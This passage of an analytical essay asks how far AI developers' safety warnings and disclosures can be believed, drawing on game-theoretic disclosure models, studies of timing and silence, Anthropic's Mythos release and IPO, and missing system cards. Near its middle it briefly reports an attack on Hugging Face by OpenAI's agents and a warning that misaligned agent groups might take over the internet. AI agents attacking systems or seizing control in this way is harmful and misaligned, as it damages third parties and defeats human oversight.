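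The fear is too old for companies to have invented it as marketing. They may still not believe each new warning, since a company can take up an old and widely held concern when it becomes useful.

Staff with less to gain share the fear. Hubinger has warned of human extinction while working at Anthropic, and Coxon did so after resigning. Employees often own shares in their companies, so they have a financial interest too. But one researcher's post about extinction is unlikely to raise the value of those shares much, and it could easily annoy an employer preparing to sell stock.

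Meta's Zuckerberg and LeCun spent years playing down the danger of AI. If alarming people were a reliable way to sell AI, Meta should have done it too. Critics who see the warnings as marketing can answer that companies have different brands, and that raising fears helps a company that sells itself on safety. That answer has some merit, but it weakens the general claim that warnings are good for business.

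The best argument for sincerity is that Anthropic held back a model it could have sold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by members of its security team, says they had been most concerned by the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. It calls the model's skill at developing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release, wording that allows for other motivations.

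The strength of the restriction as evidence depends on what Anthropic would have done if it had thought the model safe. Suppose a company that issues such a warning would restrict the model with probability 0.6 if it believed the warning and 0.2 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who began at even odds should now think it 75% likely that the company believes its warning. But if the company was short of computing power and might have had to ration the model anyway, the second probability could be as high as 0.5. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the reader should move only to about 55%. Evidence that Anthropic had enough computing power to launch Mythos Preview widely in April would therefore help settle the dispute more than another argument about its motives.

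### How a warning can speed up a rival

Ding points out that a company can be hurt when people think its technology is ahead, because a rival may respond by working faster. People who describe warnings as promotion usually assume that this impression helps the company. Ding's model shows how the risk of speeding up a rival affects which laboratories choose to warn, and how much a rival can learn from a warning.

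The model has two laboratories. The first has tested its AI system and privately knows whether the test found a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. If it found a danger, it can publish proof or stay silent; otherwise it must stay silent. When it publishes, defenders fix the problem. The second laboratory, its rival, sees whether the first has published a warning and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its research.

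In Ding's numerical example, 20% of tests find a danger. Of the laboratories with a dangerous finding, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without one. Before any announcement, the rival therefore thinks the chance that the first laboratory is advanced is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

The rival gains 10 by speeding up if the first laboratory is advanced, because there is a lead worth contesting, and gains nothing otherwise. It loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident that hurts the rival too. Without any news, the rival expects a net loss of 1.4 from speeding up, so it doesn't. After a warning, these losses total 6, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 60% sure that the first laboratory is advanced.

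The first laboratory gains 4 by issuing a warning, a benefit Ding calls *b*. Preparing the report causes a loss equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses a further 3 and a less advanced one a further 1, because the advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. So if the rival speeds up after a warning with probability *x*, an advanced laboratory warns only when its loss from preparing the report is below 4 − 3*x*, and a less advanced one only when that loss is below 4 − *x*. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often than less advanced ones whenever the rival might speed up in response.

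The rival's reaction in turn depends on who warns. If it never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones. Speeding up would then be worthwhile. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only about 44% of warnings would come from them, and it would lose by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up just often enough for 60% of warnings to come from advanced laboratories:

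0.7(4 − 3*x*) / [0.7(4 − 3*x*) + 0.3(4 − *x*)] = 0.6

This gives *x* ≈ 0.61, so the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The cut-offs for reporting costs are then about 2.18 and 3.39. Dividing each by 12, we find that 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others. If the reporting cost were 3, a less advanced laboratory would issue the warning, while an advanced one would withhold the same evidence.

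A voluntary warning thus raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the sender is advanced from 22% to 60%. If an auditor had published a dangerous finding at random, the estimate would have risen to 70%. So a warning is evidence of progress, but weaker evidence than it would be if every laboratory were equally willing to issue one.

The example also bears on the argument about marketing, because every warning in the model is true even though most of the laboratory's benefit is of the kind that critics suspect. Only 0.75 of its benefit of 4 comes from making an accident less likely. The other 3.25 is an outside reward, which could be a subsidy or good publicity.

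The size of the reward still matters for safety. A laboratory that gets no outside reward will warn only when the defenders' fixes prevent more harm than the rival's reaction causes, so voluntary warnings make accidents less likely. A large reward can reverse this effect. When Ding raises the total benefit from 4 to 7, laboratories issue nearly twice as many warnings, but the rival speeds up after each one, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn.

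### Adding a confidential channel

Ding next lets the laboratory warn defenders privately, without the rival finding out. A private warning reaches fewer defenders, so its benefit is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory will prefer it if the expected loss from the rival's reaction to a public warning, 3*x*, is more than the 0.25 it gives up, which happens when *x* exceeds about 8%.

At the balance point, the rival speeds up 8% of the time, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so in confidence. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to react. If it sped up less often, every advanced laboratory that reported would do so in public, and the rival would want to react every time.

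| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 28% | 33% |
| Rival's belief, after a public warning, that the sender is advanced | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

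After a public warning, the rival holds the same belief in both columns, even though it reacts far less often in the second. An analyst who looked only at published warnings could therefore miss most of the benefit of the confidential channel.

### What Ding's model assumes away

The model can't be used to determine whether a company believes its warnings, because it allows only verified warnings. In the model, a laboratory can hide a danger but can't invent or exaggerate one. On April 7, by contrast, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of the flaws it said it had found.

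The warnings in Ding's model also contain no direct claims about capability, so the rival has to infer progress from the danger alone. Ding acknowledges that Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its warning, so OpenAI could judge the model's capability from those scores. The 60% belief and the 61% reaction rate follow from invented numbers, so they don't apply to OpenAI or any other company.

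Another assumption is that the rival can still catch up. If the first laboratory's lead were too large to challenge, the rival might give up after seeing evidence of progress. Advanced laboratories would then have a reason to speak more often, which would reverse the main result.

There is little direct evidence of how real rivals respond. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber within about a month of the Mythos announcement, but it had been running a restricted-access programme for security work since February, and Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed its release schedule. He gives a clearer example from mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a developer reacting to news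 of a rival's progress, but the news was not a safety warning.

### Questions to ask of any warning

Readers should judge each claim in a warning separately, because a company may prove that one flaw exists and then ask readers to trust it about thousands of others. A government institute's test deserves more weight than a review by contractors the company hired, provided the institute was free to publish an unfavourable result. Claims that outsiders will be able to check by a fixed date also deserve some credit in advance, because a company would embarrass itself by making claims it knew were false.

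Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, but it released the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on June 9, two months after the announcement. According to mythos.one, a website about the models, the public got a version called Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 relaxed some of those safeguards for trusted partners. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales, plus any business lost to the safeguards since. That is a real cost, but much smaller than that of withholding a model for good.

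Readers of a danger warning can check who heard it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a laboratory's decision about when to give defenders and attackers a new model. Early access for defenders alone helps them because they need time to test their fixes and get users to install them, while giving the model to both sides at once or withholding it from both does not help. The optimal head start depends on how much the laboratory loses by delaying general release. The paper uses capability estimates from a panel of language models, so its exact results are uncertain, but its reasoning about the order of access does not depend on those estimates.

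Anthropic largely followed that order. Many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials. A company that feared attacks would want defenders to start work before attackers heard about the model. One that wanted only attention would have less reason to wait, though still some, because early users can provide endorsements, and Anthropic included its partners' findings in the announcement. The early access was also not confidential in Ding's sense, because one launch partner, Google, owns a rival developer.

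## Reading the timing of a disclosure

Companies usually have some choice about when to publish what they know. Economists have studied what outsiders can infer from that choice, and two of their theories seem to conflict. In one, senders with weak claims tend to release them late, while in the other, investors respond more favourably to late disclosures.

### Waiting to avoid scrutiny

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who wants to look good to an audience on a fixed date, such as election day. The sender obtains a claim at a random time and privately knows whether it is sound. The audience checks the claim from its release until the fixed date. An early release gives the audience more time to expose a weak claim, but it also suggests that the sender has nothing to hide. In equilibrium, senders with sound claims release them at once, while senders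 with weak ones tend to wait.

The values behind the paper's graphs show how much the date can matter. The audience starts at even odds that the sender's claim is sound. The sender has a 63% chance of obtaining the claim before the deadline, and checking it for the whole period would expose a weak claim 86% of the time. The model's formulas then give these beliefs:

| When the sender releases the claim | Audience's belief that it is sound, before any checking |
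|---|---|
| In the first 46% of the period | 100% |
| Halfway through | 81% |
| 70% of the way through | 47% |
| 90% of the way through | 37% |
| Never | 34% |

A sender with a weak claim gains nothing by releasing it halfway through to look more credible. The claim would have a 37% chance of surviving the remaining scrutiny, and if it survived, the audience would be 92% sure it was sound. If it failed, the audience would know it was weak. The audience's confidence would therefore average 0.37 × 0.92 = 0.34, the same as if the sender had stayed silent.

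Timing is much less informative when checking is slow. If a full period of scrutiny would expose only about 10% of weak claims, the audience's belief ranges from 52% for a release on the first day to 49% for silence. A warning that AI may one day kill everyone resembles this case, because nobody can refute it by a set date. The speaker has little scrutiny to avoid, so the audience learns little from the date about whether the warning is well founded.

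### Why investors may welcome a late disclosure

*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) studies a manager who may learn up to two results over two periods and can publish or withhold each one. Investors can verify a published result immediately, but they don't know when the manager learned it or whether there is a second one. If the manager publishes only one result, the final share price is at least as high when that result comes out in the second period as in the first.

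The explanation is what investors infer about the unpublished result. Suppose an AI developer publishes one strong test score. Investors think there is a 60% chance that it has no second score yet, in which case they would expect a 50. They also think there is a 20% chance that it is hiding a 30 and a 20% chance that it is hiding a 10. On average, they expect the second score to be 38.

If the strong score came out late, the developer might have obtained the other score first, when it had nothing else to show. A developer with a 30 might have published it then, because silence would have looked even worse. Investors can therefore treat a hidden 30 as less likely. Because 30 was below their average expectation, ruling it out completely would raise that average to 40.

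The two theories make different assumptions about how an audience checks disclosures. Gratton and colleagues point out that in models like Guttman's, the audience verifies a disclosure instantly and with certainty, so a company can't protect a false one by delaying it. Guttman's theory concerns what the company has left unpublished, while Gratton's concerns whether a published claim is true. One announcement can involve both questions. When Anthropic announced Mythos, outsiders could check a few software flaws immediately but had to wait months to check others.

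A third theory explains why bad news often arrives in clusters. According to Guttman and colleagues, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) found that bad external news makes a company more likely to release its own information. Suppose investors value a silent company at $100 a share, and its private news would reduce that to $90, so it stays silent. If bad news about the industry then reduces the value of a silent company to $80, while the private news would put it at $85, the company gains by disclosing. Several AI developers might therefore admit to problems in the same week without having coordinated.

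### Evidence on scandals, share sales and Fridays

Gratton and colleagues tested their theory on 15 scandals that the Washington Post reported during the first terms of five US presidents, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush. They coded a scandal as real if they found later verification of damaging conduct. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last quarter before the election, while real ones were scattered across the term. The sample is tiny, and the difference in timing was not statistically significant at the 5% level over the whole term (p = 0.114). It was significant in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but that test used only 10 scandals.

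Gratton and colleagues also looked at US companies that went public between 1983 and 2016. Companies whose shares later beat the market tended to have left more time between announcing the offering and the first trade. The sample included 529 offerings with three years of later returns and 403 with five. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that strong and weak companies left equal gaps, but only the five-year results fully fitted the pattern the theory predicts. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the weaker companies rushed to avoid scrutiny or simply needed money sooner.

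The belief that companies bury bad news on Fridays has mixed support. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that the initial share price reaction was 15% smaller for Friday announcements than for those on other weekdays, and the delayed reaction was 70% larger. Trading volume was 8% lower. The coming weekend seemed to distract investors. An earlier working paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that disappointing results were 45% more likely on Fridays. If 30% of announcements on other days were disappointing, about 44% of Friday ones would be, so most Friday announcements would still not be bad news.

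deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found that managers do report bad news on Fridays but that investors pay no less attention then. Their measures included news coverage, downloads of company filings and how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. Thornock told IR Impact's *Friday* (2014) that companies reporting on Fridays actually tended to get more downloads. Share prices also fell when companies merely scheduled a Friday announcement, which suggests that investors had guessed what was coming. Managers had more success after trading hours and on busy days, when attention really was lower.

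Data breaches give managers a similar opportunity, because disclosure laws often leave them some choice of date. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found that US-listed companies tended to announce breaches when other news was likely to compete for attention. Companies may also choose such days for legal reasons. If a company's shares fall on the same day as the whole market, investors who sue will find it harder to show how much of the fall the company caused.

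Companies about to sell shares, by contrast, want investors to notice them. Guttman and colleagues' model predicts that managers who care more about the short-term share price will disclose sooner. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) found that listed companies sharply increased their disclosures in the six months before a new share offering. Shares in the companies that increased disclosure most rose beforehand but fell much further than other issuers' shares when the offering was announced, which suggests that some of the extra publicity was hype.

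The best evidence of self-interested timing comes from *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans et al., 2018). Shares vest when an executive gains the right to sell them. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to be a response to current news. Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives released about 20% more discretionary news in months when their shares vested, and that the extra news was positive. This is strong evidence about why the executives chose those months, but the news could still have been true.

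### How many coincidences would chance produce?

Before looking at what a company published, a reader who suspects strategic timing should make a calendar of the funding rounds, votes, rival launches and court dates that the company could have known about in advance. The reader should also decide how close a post must be to an event to count as a match, then compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

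Suppose a company publishes 40 notable posts a year, and the calendar has 12 separate seven-day windows around important events. The windows cover 84 days, or 23% of the year. If the company chose its dates at random, about 9 posts would fall inside a window by luck:

40 × 84 / 365 ≈ 9.2

Nine matches would therefore be no evidence of strategic timing. Fifteen or more would be harder to dismiss, since chance would produce that many in only about 3% of years. If each window were widened to fifteen days, the windows would cover almost half the year and the expected number of matches would rise to about 20, so a critic who chooses the window after seeing the posts can make almost any company's timing look strategic.

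Companies publish mostly on weekdays and often release several documents with a new model, so real posts are not spread evenly. A better test shifts the whole series of posts by a random number of weeks, keeping the gaps between them the same and wrapping any that run past December back to January. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance would produce at least as many matches as the real dates did.

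### Publicity rules around a share offering

When a company goes public, lawyers determine the timing of some of its disclosures. US law forbids the company to offer shares to the general public until it publicly files a registration statement, although it may sound out large institutional investors before then. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that raises interest in the shares. In 2004, for example, Google had to reprint a Playboy interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it shortly before the offering.

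A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so Anthropic announced its draft S-1 on June 1, 2026 in a few sentences under Rule 135, which permits a limited notice of a planned offering. After the public filing on October 26, the company could make spoken offers, and written ones through its prospectus, but could not sell shares until the registration took effect. Throughout, it could keep releasing the kind of factual information it normally gave customers.

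These rules can explain why an executive says little about a company's finances, so silence on that subject during an offering is weak evidence of bad news. They can also affect when an executive publishes an essay. A safe harbour can protect statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading during the 30 days before the filing. A cautious lawyer would prefer a controversial essay to appear well before the filing or after the sale, whether or not the executive believed what it said.

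### Anthropic's calendar in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic announces its confidential draft S-1 |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| November 3 | US midterm elections |
| November 10 | Anthropic sets a price range and begins meeting investors |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares start trading |
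| Late November, probably | Amodei publishes his legislative proposals |

The November 10 date has a simple legal explanation. A company that uses confidential review must file publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow begins, and November 10 was exactly 15 days after October 26. Anthropic set the price range at $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this valuation came during a sell-off in AI shares and was well below the $2 trillion that some people had floated weeks earlier, so Anthropic evidently couldn't arrange the market conditions it preferred.

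Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they gave up about half of that gain by the close, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

Gratton and colleagues' finding about share offerings is hard to apply here. Anthropic started trading 171 days after announcing its draft, which looks like confidence, but investors had only 24 days with the public S-1, which might look like haste. The 24-day period is the relevant one for scrutiny of the prospectus, but many companies file confidentially and begin their roadshows as soon as the law allows, so a short one isn't good evidence that Anthropic was hiding something.

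### Amodei's September call for a slowdown

In his essay, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

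Critics noticed the approaching share sale. The Chinese commentary account 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's snap of the fingers"), argued that the essay was meant to cover slowing growth. It suggested that because publicity rules prevented Amodei from defending Anthropic's finances, he presented moving slowly to investors as a choice. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, noted that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

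Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (Marcus, 2026). Managers would have seen most of the third-quarter figures by September 12, so they had the motive that 锦缎 described. But an essay could only distract investors until they saw the numbers in the prospectus. Growth of 47% a quarter would also still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, so the figure was not obviously embarrassing.

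The timing is weak evidence for this theory. The essay appeared 44 days before the public filing, so it falls outside a seven-day window around any of the four offering dates. Windows of 44 days on either side of those dates would include it, but they would cover 200 days of 2026, so a post published on a random day that year would have a 55% chance of falling inside one.

September 12 was also close to several events that had little to do with the share sale. As Randall reported, Coxon had just resigned, Hubinger had just posted his estimate of the risk of extinction, and Anthropic had released a report on criminal and other misuse of its models. President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit the same month, which would have been a natural occasion to propose coordination with China. Anyone who attributes the timing to the share sale should say why it is a better explanation than these events.

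Amodei was not trying to bury bad news at a weekend either. He published on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. If Amodei wanted to raise Anthropic's share price, this was a risky way to do it, as Monday's fall in AI shares showed. But he may have cared more about how investors compared Anthropic with its rivals.

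### Rivals' timing

Altman made two statements that weekend, and they need different explanations. His "ill-advised" remark about going public, which put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, came from an interview that Fortune published on the same day as Amodei's essay. Magazines normally interview people beforehand and choose their own publication dates, so the shared date may not be evidence of Altman's plans.

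Altman publicly agreed with Amodei hours after the essay appeared, so the essay explains the timing. According to 锦缎, Altman added that setting a pace for frontier development had been the main subject of OpenAI's internal discussions in recent weeks. This claim is more informative than his agreement because it describes past discussions, and employees could contradict it if it were false. But it is only modest evidence of what Altman believes, since a slowdown might also have suited OpenAI commercially.

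锦缎 also reported that Elon Musk said "Dario is right" days after dismissing an Anthropic researcher's extinction warning as a "psy op". Musk's estimate of the danger probably didn't change much in that time, so the reversal is better evidence of a change in what he wanted to say in public. He may have distrusted the researcher's motives but agreed with Amodei's proposal, or he may have had his own reasons for wanting a slowdown.

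Launch times can reveal rivalry between developers. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6. If each company made ten major launches a year on random working days, out of 250, they would launch on the same day an average of 10 × 10 / 250 = 0.4 times a year, or once every two and a half years. Launches within minutes of each other should be much rarer, though not as rare as they first appear, because both companies tend to launch during the Californian morning.

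So at least one company was probably watching the other, but that doesn't affect how we should read OpenAI's decision to treat its model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the system card that day because it was launching the model. Competition for attention can determine when a company publishes a safety finding without affecting what its evaluators concluded.

### Motive and belief

Someone who sincerely believes a warning also wants people to hear it, so convenient timing counts against sincerity only if insincere speakers are more likely to choose it. Suppose an executive would publish a warning at a commercially useful time with probability 0.5 if they believed it and 0.7 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.71, so a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the executive believed the warning should lower it to about 42%, even if the timing was plainly strategic.

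Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei's proposals, accepted that commercial interest and genuine concern could coexist. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was real, but stressed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. He added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

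Karpf's point about the delay has some force, but Amodei's stated beliefs don't imply that he should have postponed the sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Someone who held those views might well want the money from a share sale, and so might someone who held none of them. If the first person would go ahead with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.95, the decision to proceed would lower a reader's probability that his concern was genuine only from 50% to about 46%.

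The date a speaker learned of a danger can be more informative than what else was happening when they announced it. According to 锦缎, Amodei's September essay relied partly on an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet. If he reached that estimate as soon as he heard about the attack, he waited roughly two months to share it, which was between a sixth and a third of the time he thought was left.

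That would count somewhat against the urgency of his belief, though he may have had innocent reasons, such as reaching the estimate later or needing time to agree on commitments like Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Dated drafts or messages would help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic's staff had written the same warning in July and executives had held it until September, the July draft would be evidence of belief even though the delay would be evidence of strategy.

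The November essay helps test whether the September one was only a sales pitch. Amodei dated it just "November 2026", but National Review reported on it on December 1 (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), so it probably came out after Anthropic's shares had started trading. If he had called for a slowdown only to help sell those shares, he would have had less reason to continue once they were trading. Instead he outlined five-part legislation, including limits on how fast AI could be used to improve itself. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of that limit internally.

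Suppose the probability that Amodei would make these proposals after the sale was 0.6 if he believed in the danger and 0.3 if he did not. A reader who began 50% confident that he believed in it should move to about 67%. The second probability is well above zero because the share price still matters to Anthropic after the sale and the proposed rules might suit it better than its rivals. The elections could also explain the date. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, so late November was a sensible time to propose a law. This was equally true for a sincere campaigner and for a company that only wanted to write the rules.

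## Reading silence and omission

A company that can choose when to publish a finding can also choose never to publish it. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that companies should often be unable to stay silent. If everyone knows that a company has a result, and the company could prove it without effort or harm to itself, readers should assume the worst if it stays silent. Every company with something better to report will then disclose it, a process economists call unravelling.

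### Why silence should mean the worst

Suppose several AI developers test their safeguards and each gets a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every score equally likely. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, and wants readers to think its score is high.

If readers inferred nothing from silence, they would guess that a silent developer had the average score, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then publish. Once readers notice this, they know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 gain by publishing too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer their score from their silence.

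### What stops unravelling

Publishing may be costly. Verrecchia (1983) studied this case, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general condition. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing costs a company 0.1 on the same scale. If companies below some cut-off T stay silent, readers will value a silent company at T/2. A company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

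T − 0.1 = T/2

So T is 0.2, and readers value silent companies at 0.1. If the cost were 0.5 or more, no company would publish. Writing a safety report costs a large developer little in staff time, but publishing a method of attack could be very costly.

Companies may also stay silent because of rivals. According to Smith, a company will still publish good news if it discourages competitors, as news of a technical lead might. But if the news would help competitors or attract new ones, the company may prefer to hide it. In a model by Wagenhofer (1990), companies sometimes publish only middling results. Silence can therefore conceal success. In Ding's model, advanced laboratories might withhold warnings for a similar reason.

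The third obstacle is doubt about whether the company has a result. Dye (1985) introduced this idea, and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). A company that never ran a test usually can't prove that it didn't, so a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that readers think the company has a result with probability q. Silent companies are then a mixture. Those with no result have an average quality of 0.5, while those hiding a result below the cut-off have an average of T/2. At the cut-off, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so T must equal the readers' estimate for a silent company:

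T = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

When q is 0.5, this simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T ≈ 0.41. The table shows how T changes as readers become more certain that the company ran the test.

| Chance that the company has a result | It hides anything below | Chance that it stays silent | Chance that a silent company is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
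| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more likely it is that a company ran a test, the more strongly its silence suggests a poor result. If that probability is 50%, most silent companies are not hiding a poor result, and readers should rate them only a little below average. If it is 99%, few companies stay silent, and nearly all of those that do are hiding a poor result.

A company may be able to stay ignorant on purpose. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) pointed out that a seller might avoid testing a product so that nobody can later demand the results. So even a true statement that a company never ran a test may not be reassuring.

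Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, which these models can't fully explain. They may fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet, or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

### How people read silence in practice

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. In each round, a computer gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5. That player could report it truthfully or leave the message blank, and a second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

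In the 2018 working paper by Jin and colleagues, 324 people each played 45 rounds. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Among players who got no feedback, the numbers that senders hid averaged about 1.8, while receivers guessed about 2.3. Senders had a good idea of what receivers would guess, so they could see that they would earn more by hiding a 2 than by reporting it.

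Receivers guessed better when they learned the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got this feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the message was blank, and the true average was 1.46. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not noticeably improve receivers' guesses, and neither did showing them how often senders had hidden each number.

People who read AI safety reports seldom find out what a company left unpublished, so they are more like the players without feedback and will probably trust silence too much. But a reader who always assumed the worst would also have done badly in this experiment, since the hidden numbers were often 2s and occasionally higher.

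Films provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Critics later ranked the 163 unscreened films about 32 percentile points below the others, on average. Yet the unscreened films took 20–30% more at the box office than otherwise similar screened films. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that audiences tended to be disappointed afterwards, which suggests that some had not realised what a lack of reviews meant.

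Brown and colleagues caution that withholding a film from critics may not have caused the extra revenue, since studios could have chosen to withhold the films that would benefit. But studios withheld about 6% of films in the first six years and 18% in the last four, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning that withholding paid.

### Missing and late safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without publishing a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April.

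In Dye's theory, a company can stay silent without outsiders assuming the worst because they can't be sure it has anything to disclose. Google removed that doubt when it said it had done the tests. But it had also promised to publish, and a company has little chance of hiding a result permanently by delaying a few weeks. The delay is therefore better evidence of Google's priorities than of what its tests showed.

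xAI made no such promise when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It said it had carried out internal evaluations but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025). That was probably meant to reassure people, but it should have had the opposite effect. If it raised a reader's confidence that xAI had results from 50% to 90%, the reader's estimate of those results should have fallen from 0.41 to 0.24 on the scale used above. xAI published a card in August, so the silence lasted about six weeks.

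OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and so would not get one. This explanation is reasonable if OpenAI had already reported on a more capable model, because the weaker model would be unlikely to add new dangers. It would be less convincing for a model that outperformed its predecessors at something dangerous.

A harder case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro was likely the best model in the world for some dangerous tasks. They had noticed a similar gap with GPT-5.2 Pro when they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on it instead of the cheaper version and saw a sizeable improvement.

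Commenters pointed Mahajan and the co-author to OpenAI's explanation for an earlier Pro model, GPT-5 Pro. That model was the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model with extra parallel computation, so OpenAI considered the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the tests. The two then corrected their post, though they still wanted separate results.

If OpenAI followed the same policy for GPT-5.4 Pro, it probably had few results to hide, and the missing card is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. But OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 Pro, running the biology tests on it because the ordinary version was near the High threshold and extra computation could raise the scores. So OpenAI knew that the ordinary version could be a poor proxy for Pro, and its decision about when to test Pro separately deserves more scrutiny than the missing card.

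Google's more recent conduct looks better, because a safety report published shortly after a restricted release is less worrying than one published after millions of people have the model. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed on October 13, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also dates from October.

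### Tests that disappear or change

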